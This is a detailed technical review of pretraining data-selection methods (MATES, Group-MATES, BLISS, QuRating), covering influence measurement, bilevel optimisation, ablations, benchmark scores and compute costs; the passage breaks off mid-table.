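The correlations are all positive but well below 1, so scores from one stage predict influence at another only moderately well. Scores at step 10,000 agree better with those at step 30,000 than with those at step 20,000, so the change is not quite a steady drift. Some of the disagreement may come from short-term fluctuation, because the learning rate stays constant for most of a MATES run and keeps the parameters moving. Measuring influence at two points a few hundred steps apart would show how much of the change is fluctuation, but the closest points in this comparison are 10,000 steps apart.

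Yu and colleagues also compared the regularly updated scorer with two static ones. The static scorers were trained on influences measured on a model that had been trained on random data, for 10,000 steps in one case and 50,000 in the other. Neither reached a rank correlation of 0.5 with the influences measured during the run, while the updated scorer improved to about 0.7 by step 40,000. Part of that improvement may come from having more data rather than more recent data, because the updated scorer learns from additional measurements at every stage.

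The updated scorer also led to higher accuracy on the nine benchmarks. Static selection did worst early in training, and the gap was smaller later. The benchmark results are better evidence for updating than the scorer's accuracy at predicting influence, since more accurate predictions matter only if they produce a better model.

A case study gives a few examples of texts whose rank changed. The ranks are out of 80,000 randomly sampled sequences, and rank 0 is the most helpful.

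| Text | Best rank shown | Rank at another point |
|---|---|---|
| Blog with a biblical-style story | 0 at step 10,000 | 6,376 at step 20,000 |
| Wikipedia article on an American football player | 1 at step 20,000 | 22,998 at step 30,000 |
| Teaching slides on critical thinking | 3 at step 30,000 | 452 at step 40,000 |
| Web page about forklift training courses | 1 at step 40,000 | 5,954 at step 10,000 |

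Yu and colleagues read these as a progression from simple narrative to facts, then academic text, and finally rare knowledge. Four texts are far too few to establish that. Picking the top-ranked texts at one point also guarantees that most of them will rank lower at another, even if the differences between the rankings are pure noise. The falls are also smaller than they look, because rank 6,376 is still in the top 8% and only the Wikipedia article dropped out of the top fifth.

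The forklift page is rambling and barely coherent, with a line about throwing training material against a wall and "hoping something sticks". GPT-3.5 would probably not have rated it highly for educational value or writing style. Either the page helped the model in a way that a reader would miss, or its score was an accident of a single training step. A signal based on training can capture help that readers miss, but one measurement per example is not enough to rule out an accident.

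### Temperature, update interval and selection ratio

Yu and colleagues tested the settings by varying one at a time over the last 10,000 steps of training the 410-million-parameter model, starting from step 40,000. The table gives the nine-task average with no worked examples in the prompt and with two.

| Temperature | Steps between updates | No worked examples | Two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
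| 1 | 10,000 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 45.0 | 45.4 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 45.6 | 46.0 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the lower scores at temperature 0 to a loss of variety and those at temperature 2 to weak selection. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from one benchmark, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ. The model scored 60.6% on it at temperature 1, 57.4% at temperature 0 and 56.2% at temperature 2. Without BoolQ, and with no worked examples in the prompt, temperature 1 leads the other two by only 0.3 and 0.4 points.

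More frequent updates made little difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that influence changes little within 5,000 steps. Another possible explanation is that the target model's accuracy is not very sensitive to how recent the scores are, at least this late in training. Most of the harm from static selection occurred earlier, which fits the second explanation.

Yu and colleagues also varied the share of the pool that MATES keeps, from one in 200 to one in two. Every ratio beat random selection, but the highest and lowest did worse than those in between. The best share was lower for the one-billion-parameter model than for the smaller model, and they suggest that larger models may benefit from stricter selection, such as keeping 10%. The strictest setting probably also tests the effect of repeating text. One two-hundredth of C4 is about 1.1 billion tokens, while a full stage uses 5.2 billion,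 so the model would have to read the same text about five times.

### Do the influences add up?

MATES measures the effect of one example at a time but trains on millions of them. Like DsDm, it therefore assumes that these effects add up, which is not true for duplicates.

Yu and colleagues ran one check that bears on this assumption. They trained the model for one step on a batch of 16 examples instead of a single one, and recorded the change in reference loss for 80,000 such batches. Each example could appear in several batches. They then scored every example using LASSO regression, which models each batch's result as a sum of contributions from its examples. The rank correlation between these scores and the single-example influences was 0.898.

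The result is reassuring about noise, since an example's rank doesn't depend much on whether it is measured alone or with other examples. But it is weak evidence that the examples' contributions are additive. The regression assumes they are, so it finds the best additive scores whether or not the assumption is true. A better test would be how accurately those scores predict the results of new batches.

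Effects within a single step are also the easiest case, because the gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so the examples' effects on the loss nearly add up as long as the step is small. Interactions mostly arise between steps, when earlier text has already changed the model. MATES uses one set of scores for 10,000 steps, but the check covers only one step. Yu and colleagues note that many advanced capabilities build up over training.

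### Group-MATES

In *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, two of the designers of MATES and four researchers at Meta compared sets of examples chosen for their individual influences with sets chosen for their combined influence (Yu, Peng et al., 2025). The two sets diverged after about 100 examples, fewer than MATES uses in a single training step.

Their explanation follows an example's effect through the rest of training. If the model trains on x and then on many later batches, the influence of x on the final reference loss is proportional to

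g_refᵀ [∏ (I − η_j H_j)] g_x

The product runs over all the later steps, where η_j is the learning rate at step j and H_j is the Hessian for that step's batch. If the Hessians were all zero, each factor would be the identity matrix I and leave g_x unchanged. Only the alignment of g_ref and g_x would remain, which is roughly what MATES measures. Otherwise, each later batch changes how much of the effect of x survives. A batch of similar text tends to shrink that effect, because the similar text would have moved the model in the same direction anyway.

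Computing this product for a whole corpus is out of the question, so Group-MATES learns about interactions from pairs. It trains the current model on one example and then on another, and measures the total change in reference loss. It repeats this for 80,000 pairs and trains a small text-embedding model to predict the results with the formula

influence(x₁, x₂) = v₁ + α(1 − sim/β) × v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the predicted influences of the two examples on their own, and sim is the similarity of their embeddings, from −1 to 1. α and β both start at 1 and change during training. Suppose both are still 1 and each example has a predicted influence of 0.004. If the similarity is 1, the pair scores 0.004, so the second example adds nothing. If it is 0, the pair scores 0.008, the simple sum assumed in MATES. If it is −0.5, the pair scores 0.010, more than the sum.

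Most random pairs of web pages have little to do with each other, so they reveal little about how examples interact. Group-MATES therefore uses its first scorer to find pairs with unusually high or low influence or similarity, then measures those pairs and trains the scorer again. This second round raised the best rank correlation with measured group influence by about 0.2, and a third round added little.

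Group-MATES selects data one example at a time, adding whichever example the scorer predicts will help most given those already chosen. Comparing every example with every other would take too long, so it first sorts the pool into 10,000 clusters by embedding and selects within each cluster. This ignores interactions between clusters, which were weaker on average than those within clusters.

Yu and colleagues' example of texts that help each other pairs a formal definition of the greatest common divisor with a worked solution to an equation that uses it. Their example of texts that partly cancel each other is a pair of passages about the role of schools and teachers. These passages overlap in subject but are far from duplicates, so removing duplicates would not remove all the interactions. The scorer detected cancellation well but missed many of the strongest cases of texts helping each other.

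The gains over MATES were uneven. Yu and colleagues trained models on text from the DataComp-LM benchmark, whose makers had already filtered it heavily. They used 128 examples from FLAN, a collection of instruction-style tasks, as the reference set. The score is an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100.

| Selection | 412M parameters, 32.8B tokens | 1.4B parameters, 28B tokens |
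|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| MATES | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Group-MATES | 23.5 | 30.7 |

The paper reports a relative improvement over random selection of 10.1% for the smaller model and 4.2% for the larger one, or 2.2 and 1.2 points. The lead over MATES shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.4.

Modelling interactions accounts for only part of that lead. When Yu and colleagues removed the interaction term and kept the rest of Group-MATES, the smaller model scored 22.7. So the term added about 0.8 points, and other changes, such as the different scorer and the second round of measurements, probably explain the rest. Nearly nine tenths of the term's gain came from five tasks in symbolic problem solving, where the average rose from 17.5 to 20.5. A difference concentrated in five tasks could be luck, though mathematics might well benefit most from pairing definitions with problems.

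A separate experiment suggests that much larger gains are possible. For the last 100 steps of training, Yu and colleagues selected text by measuring combined influence instead of predicting it, which nearly doubled the improvement. Measuring it throughout a full run would take far too much compute.

*Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the paper, replaces the separate pairs with measurements taken along sampled stretches of training and adds a model of about three billion parameters. Across the three model sizes, its method, Group-MATES, improved on random selection by a relative 3.5% to 9.4%, nearly twice the improvement from the best methods that score examples individually. It also cut the number of tokens needed to reach a given score by a factor of up to 1.75.

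## How does BLISS learn its scores without a pretrained judge?

BLISS trains its score model and its proxy model together, both from random starting parameters. The proxy model trains on documents weighted by the score model's scores, and BLISS updates the score model to lower the proxy model's loss on the reference set.

### The objections to pretrained judges and one-step influence

Hao and colleagues start from two objections to earlier selectors. One is that most selectors depend on pretrained models. QuRating uses GPT-3.5 and Sheared-Llama, and MATES uses BERT-base. A gain over random selection may therefore come partly from what these models had already learned rather than from the selection method. Hao and colleagues also mention the price of querying a commercial model about a large corpus, and terms of service that forbid using such a model to help train another.

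This objection applies more strongly to QuRating than to MATES. In QuRating, GPT-3.5's judgments determine which documents count as good, whereas in MATES, BERT-base only learns to reproduce measurements made on the target model. The objection also matters more to researchers than to developers, who have no reason to avoid an outside model if using it produces a better one. One could measure how much the outside model contributes by training the MATES scorer from random parameters, or by starting BLISS's score model from a pretrained one.

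The other objection is that MATES measures influence after one training step, although the target model goes on to train for thousands more. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) gives some reason to worry about this. It studied algorithms that adjust the learning rate to minimise the loss a short way ahead. These algorithms chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude, even when they minimised the loss 100 steps ahead. A small learning rate lowers the loss at once by damping the noise in the parameters, but it slows later progress.

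It is less clear whether the same bias affects the choice of training text. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) argues that researchers have seen the bias mainly when tuning settings such as the learning rate, and cites several projects that tuned other things over a short horizon without noticing much bias.

### Two nested problems

In bilevel optimisation, one optimisation problem contains another. BLISS's lower-level problem is to train the proxy model on weighted text, and its upper-level problem is to find the scores that make the trained proxy model best at predicting the reference set. If φ stands for the parameters of the score model and θ for those of the proxy model, the two problems are

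upper level: choose φ to minimise L_ref(θ*(φ))

lower level: θ*(φ) is the θ that minimises Σ P_i L_i(θ) + γ KL(θ) + λ‖θ‖²

L_ref is the loss on the reference set, which is LAMBADA, as in MATES. L_i is the proxy model's next-token loss on document i, and P_i is that document's weight:

P_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here s_i is the document's score. The expression is the same as QuRating's sampling rule at temperature 1, but BLISS uses it to weight documents in the loss rather than to sample them. The sum in the denominator should run over the whole corpus, but that is impractical, so BLISS sums over the current batch.

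The score model's last layer keeps every score between 0 and 1, so one document can count at most e (about 2.7) times as much as another. In a batch of 16, if one document scores 1 and the other fifteen score 0, the first gets a weight of 0.15 and each of the others gets 0.06.

The KL term is meant to make the proxy model's preferences among documents resemble those of the target model. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each prediction, BLISS computes Σ q ln(q/p), where q is the probability that the proxy model gives to a possible next token and p is the probability that the target model gives to it. The result is zero if the models agree completely. If there were only two possible tokens, and the proxy model gave them 0.5 each while the target model gave them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence would be 0.51. The target model's parameters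 stay fixed during this stage, and the term's coefficient γ is 0.01.

The last term, weight decay, discourages large parameters. Its coefficient λ is only one millionth.

The upper level needs its own text because a score model trained to lower the weighted training loss could simply put most of the weight on documents that are easy to predict. Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) point out this problem in *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization*, where they describe an earlier method, the Data Weighting Model (DWM). DWM also learns weights for pretraining documents by bilevel optimisation, with LAMBADA as the reference set. It adjusts the weights to improve the target model's results on LAMBADA after one training step, so, like MATES, it doesn't account for longer-term effects. It also keeps every document and changes only how much each one counts.

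Hao and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, BLISS is the first use of bilevel optimisation to select pretraining data. DWM appeared at the same conference a year earlier, so their claim holds only if weighting documents doesn't count as selecting them. Selection over a longer horizon also predates BLISS. *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (2024) treats pretraining as a process to steer over many steps, and derives conditions that the best choice of data must satisfy.

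### A toy case

The upper level requires the hypergradient, the rate at which the reference loss changes when the scores or weights change and the proxy model is retrained.

Suppose the whole model is one number, θ, and the training set consists of the points 0 and 10, with weights w and 1 − w. The loss on each point is its squared distance from θ, so the lower-level problem is to minimise

wθ² + (1 − w)(θ − 10)²

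The solution is the weighted mean, θ* = 10(1 − w). The reference set is the single point 2, so the reference loss is (θ* − 2)².

At w = 0.5, θ* is 5 and the reference loss is 9. Raising w to 0.51 moves θ* to 4.9 and lowers the reference loss to 8.41, a slope of roughly −60. The exact slope, called the hypergradient, is the derivative of (10(1 − w) − 2)², which is −20(8 − 10w), or −60 at w = 0.5. Because it is negative, w should increase. The hypergradient reaches zero at w = 0.8, where θ* is 2 and the reference loss is zero.

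For a language model, no formula gives θ* for each set of weights. But there is a formula for the hypergradient that needs only derivatives at θ*:

hypergradient = −M H⁻¹ g_ref

M describes how the gradient of the lower-level loss changes with the weights, H is the Hessian of that loss, and g_ref is the gradient of the reference loss. In the toy case, M is 20, H is 2 and g_ref is 6, which again gives −20 × 6 / 2 = −60.

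This is the influence function in another form. BLISS keeps the inverse Hessian that MATES avoids, but for a proxy model with 31 or 160 million parameters instead of the full target model.

### Three gradient steps in place of an inverse

Even 31 million parameters give a Hessian with about 10¹⁵ entries, so BLISS never forms or inverts it. It needs only the product z = H⁻¹g_ref, which is the solution of Hz = g_ref. BLISS approaches that solution by repeating the step

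z ← z − η(Hz − g_ref)

Software can compute the product Hz without storing H, much like an ordinary gradient calculation. BLISS takes three of these steps each time it updates the score model.

In the toy case, the exact value of z is 3. Starting from z = 0 with η = 0.25, the three steps give 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. The resulting hypergradient is −52.5, which has the correct sign and is close to the exact value of −60.

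BLISS then uses z to adjust the scores. If g_x is the gradient of the proxy model's loss on document x, the update pushes that document's score by an amount proportional to

P_x × (g_xᵀz − the weighted average of gᵀz over the batch)

A document's score rises if training on it would help with the reference set more than training on the rest of the batch would, and falls if it would help less. The update changes the score model's parameters, so the scores of similar documents elsewhere in the corpus move in the same direction.

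Hao and colleagues name memory use as the chief limitation of BLISS. Computing Hz raised peak memory during selection to 49 gigabytes for the 410-million-parameter target model and 75 gigabytes for the one-billion-parameter model.

### One round of selection

BLISS divides C4 into five equal shards and uses one per round. In the first round, the target model trains on randomly selected text for 10,000 steps. The proxy model also trains briefly on random text, and the score model starts as a copy of it, with a new final part that averages the internal representations of all the tokens in a document and turns the average into one number between 0 and 1.

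Each of the remaining four rounds then has the same steps:

1. Draw 0.1% of the shard at random for the bilevel training. If the shards cover all of C4, that is about 43,000 sequences.
2. Reset the proxy model to its state after the warm-up, but keep the score model from the previous round.
3. Repeat 3,000 times: train the proxy model on a weighted batch, estimate z, and update the score model.
4. Use the score model to score every sequence in the shard, and keep the top 20%.
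5. Train the target model on the selected text for 10,000 steps.

Hao and colleagues reset the proxy model so that it doesn't overfit to text from the previous round. They keep the score model because it gets better at representing and ranking documents with more training. Selection took about 5 hours in total for the 410-million-parameter model and 12 hours for the one-billion-parameter model.

During bilevel training, BLISS gives the best document in a batch at most 2.7 times as much weight as the worst, but in step 4 it keeps the top fifth of documents and discards the rest. The hypergradient measures whether slightly more weight on a document would help, given that the proxy model still trains on everything else, so it can't establish that removing four fifths of the text would help. In principle, the bilevel problem accounts for overlap between documents, because they all affect the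 proxy model together. But the final ranking scores each document separately, so a hundred similar documents can all be selected.

### How far ahead does BLISS look?

Hao and colleagues write that BLISS estimates the influence of a document "if the proxy model is trained to convergence", that is, until its loss stops falling. The hypergradient formula is valid only at θ*, which minimizes the lower-level loss. But in the experiments, the proxy model trains for only a few steps between updates of the score model.

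| Target model | Proxy model | Proxy steps per score update | Score updates per round | Most proxy steps before a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410M | 31M | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Pythia, 1B | 160M | 5 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| LLaMA, 0.5B | 134M | 4 | 1,000 | 200 |

The proxy model takes only one step per update, but it continues from where the last update left it, so its steps accumulate. If the scores change slowly enough, the proxy model can in principle stay close to the minimum as the minimum shifts. This is a standard way to save computation in bilevel optimisation, and it works well if the proxy model starts near the minimum or gets there quickly.

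That condition is doubtful here. The proxy model's learning rate is 0.00001, one hundredth of the target model's maximum, so 3,000 steps probably leave it fairly close to its warmed-up state. Hao and colleagues found that training for 5,000 steps instead of 3,000 led to nearly the same training loss, and concluded that 3,000 were enough. But they used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate during the run, so the loss levels off near the end whether or not the model has reached a minimum.

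Reaching the minimum might not be desirable, because a proxy model trained to the lowest possible loss on 43,000 sequences would partly memorise them. Stopping early may therefore lead to better text selection, but the hypergradient formula then no longer holds exactly.

An unfinished proxy model can make the update too small or even point it the wrong way. In the toy case, suppose w is 0.5 but θ has only reached 1 on its way to the minimum at 5. Then g_ref is −2, z is −1, and the formula gives +20. BLISS would lower w, but the true hypergradient is still −60, so w should go up.

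The three steps for z weaken the long-term claim further. In the formula, the inverse Hessian carries the information about long training. It gives more weight to directions in which the loss surface is flat, because the parameters travel a long way in those directions before they settle. BLISS uses a step size of η = 0.01, and the published algorithm doesn't give the starting value of z. If z starts at zero each time, three steps multiply the part of g_ref in a direction of curvature h by

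(1 − (1 − 0.01h)³) / h

For curvatures of 1 and 10, this comes to 0.030 and 0.027, whereas the true inverse would give 1 and 0.1. The small size of the numbers matters little, because BLISS updates the score model with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size. Losing the tenfold difference between the two directions is more serious. Unless curvatures are close to 100 or higher, z is almost proportional to g_ref, so the Hessian barely affects its direction.

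When z is proportional to g_ref, a document's score depends on how closely g_x aligns with g_ref, which is roughly what MATES measures with its single training step. BLISS would then differ from MATES mainly in measuring alignment on a smaller model, at thousands of points during that model's training, and relative to the other documents in the batch. That could still be an improvement, because averaging over thousands of batches should remove much of the noise in a single measurement and would cover different stages of the proxy model's training. But it would be a different advantage from the one Hao and colleagues claim. If BLISS instead carries z over from one update to the next, the estimate can improve and recover more of the Hessian's effect.

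No published ablation changes only the number of proxy steps or only the number of steps for z. Hao and colleagues say they increased the proxy steps from one to five for the larger model to get a better lower-level solution, but they also changed the proxy model. Comparing one, five and fifty proxy steps for the same target model would test the long-horizon claim directly.

### What the convergence analysis assumes

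The BLISS paper's convergence analysis borrows a theorem from *Bilevel Learning via Inexact Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Salehi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), which studies bilevel methods for restoring damaged or noisy images. The theorem covers methods that, like BLISS, use approximate hypergradients from random batches. It guarantees that the true hypergradient shrinks towards zero on average, so the method approaches a point where small changes no longer help. At best, the hypergradient's size falls in proportion to k^(−1/4) after k updates, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates.

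The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the lower-level problem is strongly convex, meaning that its loss surface is a single bowl with at least some minimum curvature in every direction. Such a surface has exactly one lowest point, which moves smoothly as the weights change. A language model's loss surface is not a single bowl, and BLISS's weight decay adds a curvature of two millionths in every direction, which is far too little to make it one.

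The error in the hypergradient must also shrink as training goes on. The best rate requires it to fall as k^(−1/4), so by update 3,000 it should be about a seventh of its starting value. A method can ensure this by solving the lower-level problem more and more precisely. BLISS keeps the number of proxy steps fixed throughout a round and always takes three steps for z, so its design doesn't ensure that the error falls. Salehi and colleagues observe that a fixed number of lower-level steps does not fit the assumptions behind such proofs. If the error stays constant, their bound stops falling at a level that depends on its size.

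BLISS may still work in practice. Neural networks are routinely trained with methods whose proofs don't apply to them, and Salehi and colleagues found that step-size settings that broke their own conditions often did better when compute was limited. But in the same experiments, the schedule for how precisely to solve the lower-level problem mattered more than the step-size schedule, and BLISS puts a fixed amount of effort into solving it. The theorem also covers only the proxy model's loss on the reference set, so even a perfect guarantee would not cover the target model's benchmark scores.

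### Removing one part at a time

Hao and colleagues tested the parts of BLISS by changing one at a time and training the 410-million-parameter target model on the resulting selection. The table compares the nine-task averages. The last column, calculated from the individual task scores, leaves out BoolQ because Hao and colleagues say it has a large effect on their averages.

| Change to BLISS | Training tokens | Standard BLISS | Changed version | Lead of standard BLISS | Lead without BoolQ |
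|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level training | 10 billion | 44.7 | 44.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Raw scores as weights | 10 billion | 44.7 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Larger proxy and score models (160M) | 10 billion | 44.7 | 44.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score model reset every round | 15 billion | 44.9 | 44.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Single-level training is the most important comparison because it removes the nesting that defines BLISS. In this version, the score model updates on the reference set while the proxy model updates on the training text, without a hypergradient. Standard BLISS leads by half a point on average, but most of that comes from BoolQ, where it scored 58.9% against 55.0%. On the other eight tasks, it averages 42.96% against 42.81%.

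On some tasks, the two versions also differed much more than those averages do, in both directions. Standard BLISS scored 3.1 points higher on LogiQA, where both versions were close to the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 3.7 points lower on HellaSwag, where both were well above guessing. This is weak support for the claim that the selection works because of bilevel optimisation.

The version with raw scores uses each score directly as a weight, without the exponential formula. For scores between 0 and 1, the formula shrinks the ratio between weights. Raw scores of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by a factor of 9, while their exponentials differ by a factor of 2.2. Hao and colleagues say the formula has the opposite effect, amplifying important documents and reducing the weight of less useful ones.

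A likelier explanation is that the formula makes the weights in each batch add up to 1. Without that constraint, the scores could all fall together, which would have much the same effect as lowering the proxy model's learning rate. The score model could then reduce the reference loss by changing how fast the proxy model learns instead of what it learns from. Wu and colleagues also found short horizons very misleading for setting the learning rate.

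Resetting the score model every round is the only change whose effect grows when BoolQ is excluded. Carrying the score model over between rounds therefore seems useful, although nearly all of the difference comes from HellaSwag, where the standard version scored 39.7% and the reset version 34.9%.

### Does the proxy model stand in for the target model?

BLISS can select well only if text that helps the proxy model also helps a target model many times larger. Removing the KL term tests this indirectly. Without the term, the proxy model reached a lower training loss, but the target model did worse on most benchmarks. Hao and colleagues report that including the term improved the average score by 1.4% and the LogiQA score by 9.3%.

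These improvements are probably relative. BLISS's LogiQA scores are all between 25% and 28%, so a gain of 9.3 points would mean the model without the KL term scored well below chance. A relative gain of 1.4% in the average is about 0.6 points.

The smaller proxy model imitated the target model better, although one might expect the opposite. The KL divergence from the target model was 0.10 for the 31-million-parameter proxy and 0.15 for the 160-million-parameter one. The smaller proxy also led to the higher benchmark average. Hao and colleagues conclude that 31 million parameters are enough for a target model of 410 million.

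The published scores comparing the two proxy sizes may contain errors. Four of the nine scores are identical to the decimal for both sizes, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The larger proxy's nine scores also average 43.7, not the 44.1 given in the paper.

In the most direct test, Hao and colleagues weighted domains instead of documents, using bilevel optimisation to learn how much to sample from each of the seven sources in a small version of SlimPajama, such as Wikipedia, books and GitHub. In one run, the lower level trained a 134-million-parameter proxy model, and in the other it trained the 300-million-parameter target model itself. The weights of most sources changed in similar ways during the two runs. Target models trained on the two resulting mixtures had similar test losses, both clearly lower than the loss with random selection.

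This is good evidence that a proxy model can find a suitable mixture of sources, but the task is much easier than selecting documents. It involves only seven numbers, each of which depends on a large amount of text, so quirks of single documents average out. The proxy model was also nearly half the size of the target model, compared with about a thirteenth or a sixth in the main experiments. A more direct test would score the same few thousand documents twice, once with the proxy model in the lower level and once with the full target model, and compare the rankings.

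## Which method scores highest when all three are compared on the same corpus?

BLISS has the highest nine-task average at both target model sizes for which all three methods have results. It leads MATES by 0.1 or 0.2 points at 410 million parameters and by 0.4 points at one billion. MATES leads QuRating by about half a point at each size.

All the target models use the architecture of Pythia, an openly published family of language models. They start from random parameters and train for 50,000 steps on about 25 billion tokens of C4.

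| Selection | 410M parameters | 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| QuRating (educational value) | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| MATES | 45.8, or 45.7 when retested | 47.5 |
| BLISS | 45.9 | 47.9 |

Yu and colleagues point out that MATES roughly doubles QuRating's gain over random selection, but the difference is only 0.6 points at each model size. MATES gained 1.3 points to QuRating's 0.7 at 410 million parameters, and 1.1 to 0.5 at one billion. In the same experiments SemDeDup, which only deduplicates, tied with QuRating at the smaller size and beat it at the larger, 47.1 to 46.9. SemDeDup and QuRating were not tested together, so we don't know how well the combination would do on C4.

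### The order changes from task to task

The averages hide a lot of disagreement between tasks. These are the scores for the one-billion-parameter models:

| Task | Random | QuRating | MATES | BLISS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 65.8 | 67.1 | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| ARC-E | 43.7 | 45.5 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| ARC-C | 25.6 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 24.8 |
| LogiQA | 27.5 | 26.9 | 28.7 | 25.8 |
| OBQA | 31.8 | 29.8 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
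| BoolQ | 60.2 | 60.3 | 60.9 | 59.8 |
| HellaSwag | 43.8 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 |
| PIQA | 68.9 | 70.2 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| WinoGrande | 50.7 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 52.9 |

The four rank in the same order as their averages only on SciQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. On LogiQA, MATES scores highest and BLISS lowest, 1.7 points below random selection. BLISS also scores below random selection on ARC-C and BoolQ, but makes up for it by beating MATES by more than two points on SciQ, HellaSwag and PIQA. QuRating beats MATES on ARC-E and PIQA but scores two points below random selection on OBQA. Of the three methods, only MATES beats random selection on every task.

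ARC-C and LogiQA deserve little weight. Guessing earns 25% on each, and every model in the table scores below 29%. Yu and colleagues describe the smaller models' answers on both as close to random guessing. Without these tasks, BLISS's lead over MATES at one billion parameters grows from 0.4 points to 1.1. At 410 million parameters, BLISS's 0.1-point lead depends on LogiQA, and MATES leads by 0.1 points on the other seven tasks. So the case for BLISS over MATES rests mostly on the larger model.

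### Who trained and tested which model

No single research group trained models with all three methods. Yu and colleagues trained the models for random selection, QuRating and MATES. Hao and colleagues trained the BLISS models and copied most of the other scores from the MATES paper, including those for random selection and QuRating.

The exception is MATES at 410 million parameters. Hao and colleagues downloaded the model that Yu and colleagues had published and reran the nine benchmarks on it. Five of the nine scores changed. PIQA fell from 68.7 to 67.8 and WinoGrande from 52.7 to 51.8, which turned two wins for MATES over BLISS into losses. If both groups tested the same saved parameters, the changes must come from the testing, perhaps from a different version of the software. Hao and colleagues give the new average as 45.7, but their nine task scores average 45.6. BLISS's lead at this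 size is therefore 0.1 to 0.3 points, depending on which group's MATES scores one uses and how one averages them.

This also affects the scores that Hao and colleagues copied. They tested BLISS with their own setup, but the scores for random selection, QuRating and the larger MATES model come from Yu and colleagues' setup. If Hao and colleagues' setup generally gives slightly lower scores, BLISS's leads over those models are slightly understated. The evidence for that is weak, because it comes from only one retested model.

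A difference in training would be harder to detect. The two groups used the same architecture, corpus, batch size and number of steps, but anything else that differed between their training runs would look like an effect of BLISS. Hao and colleagues could have checked for this by training a model on random text for the full 25 billion tokens and seeing whether it also scored 44.5 or 46.4.

The comparison puts QuRating at the greatest disadvantage, because its designers had no part in it. Yu and colleagues used only the educational-value ratings, a reasonable choice because those did best in Wettig and colleagues' own experiments. But the gain was 1.8 points in those experiments and only 0.7 and 0.5 in this comparison. The comparison also used C4 instead of SlimPajama, prompts without worked examples, and a different set of tasks. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's method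 than their own.

The ranking of MATES above QuRating is better supported than that of BLISS above QuRating, because one group trained and tested both MATES and QuRating, while the BLISS comparison combines results from two groups. Nobody has published a run that compares either later method with QuRating under the settings Wettig and colleagues prefer.

### What selection takes in compute, time and memory

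Pretraining alone takes 6.35 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for the smaller model and 17.67 × 10¹⁹ for the larger. The table shows what each selector adds. Hao and colleagues measured the times and memory for MATES and BLISS, but not for QuRating.

| | QuRating | MATES | BLISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection FLOPs, 410M (× 10¹⁹) | 20.00 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| Selection FLOPs, 1B (× 10¹⁹) | 20.00 | 2.30 | 1.86 |
| Total FLOPs, 410M (× 10¹⁹) | 26.35 | 8.11 | 8.08 |
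| Total FLOPs, 1B (× 10¹⁹) | 37.67 | 19.97 | 19.53 |
| Selection time, 410M (hours) | | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| Selection time, 1B (hours) | | 30.3 | 11.8 |
| Peak memory, 410M (gigabytes) | | 36 | 49 |
| Peak memory, 1B (gigabytes) | | 64 | 75 |

MATES and BLISS use almost the same number of FLOPs to select data. In both methods, most of that compute comes from running the small model over the corpus, which takes 1.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for MATES and 1.53 × 10¹⁹ for BLISS.

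The BLISS compute figure is suspect because Hao and colleagues give the same number for both target models. The larger target's score model has 160 million parameters and the smaller target's has 31 million, so scoring the same amount of text should take about five times as many operations for the larger target. The figure for the smaller target, the 410-million-parameter model, is probably the wrong one, which would mean that BLISS takes less compute at that size than the table shows. If the figure were right, BLISS's selection would have performed more than twice as many operations per hour as pretraining did on the same type of hardware.

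The difference in time is much clearer. BLISS selected data 3.6 times as fast as MATES for the smaller model and 2.6 times as fast for the larger. MATES is slower because it measures influence one example at a time, and processors are inefficient at small jobs. At one billion parameters, these measurements account for only 4% of MATES's total FLOPs but take about 14 hours. Pretraining takes about two days for the smaller model and four for the larger, so choosing BLISS over MATES shortens the whole process by about 20% and 15%, respectively, but BLISS needs 11 to 13 gigabytes more memory.

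For a single 410-million-parameter model, QuRating uses by far the most compute, enough to train on random text for more than four times as long. But the 20 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs go toward ratings that a developer can reuse, whereas MATES and BLISS are designed to select data anew for every run. At one billion parameters, QuRating's compute per model would fall below MATES's with the ninth model and BLISS's with the eleventh.

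One set of ratings can support a longer training run if it covers more text. Running a model over text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, QuRating's 1.3-billion-parameter rater could process about 77 billion tokens, around a third of C4, with 20 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A longer training run might need ratings for the rest of the corpus.

The FLOP total for MATES also omits the pretraining of BERT-base, and the total for QuRating can't include GPT-3.5's judgments because OpenAI has not published how much compute the model uses. BLISS trains its small models from scratch and includes that training in its total, so it omits no compute of this kind.

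### The 2.8B and LLaMA runs

Hao and colleagues also compared BLISS with MATES, but not QuRating, on two more target models: a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and a model with half a billion parameters that uses the architecture of Meta's LLaMA language models. They stopped training both models after three rounds, which was 15 billion tokens for the Pythia model.

| Target model | Selector | Round 1 (random) | Round 2 | Round 3 |
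|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8B | MATES | 45.9 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
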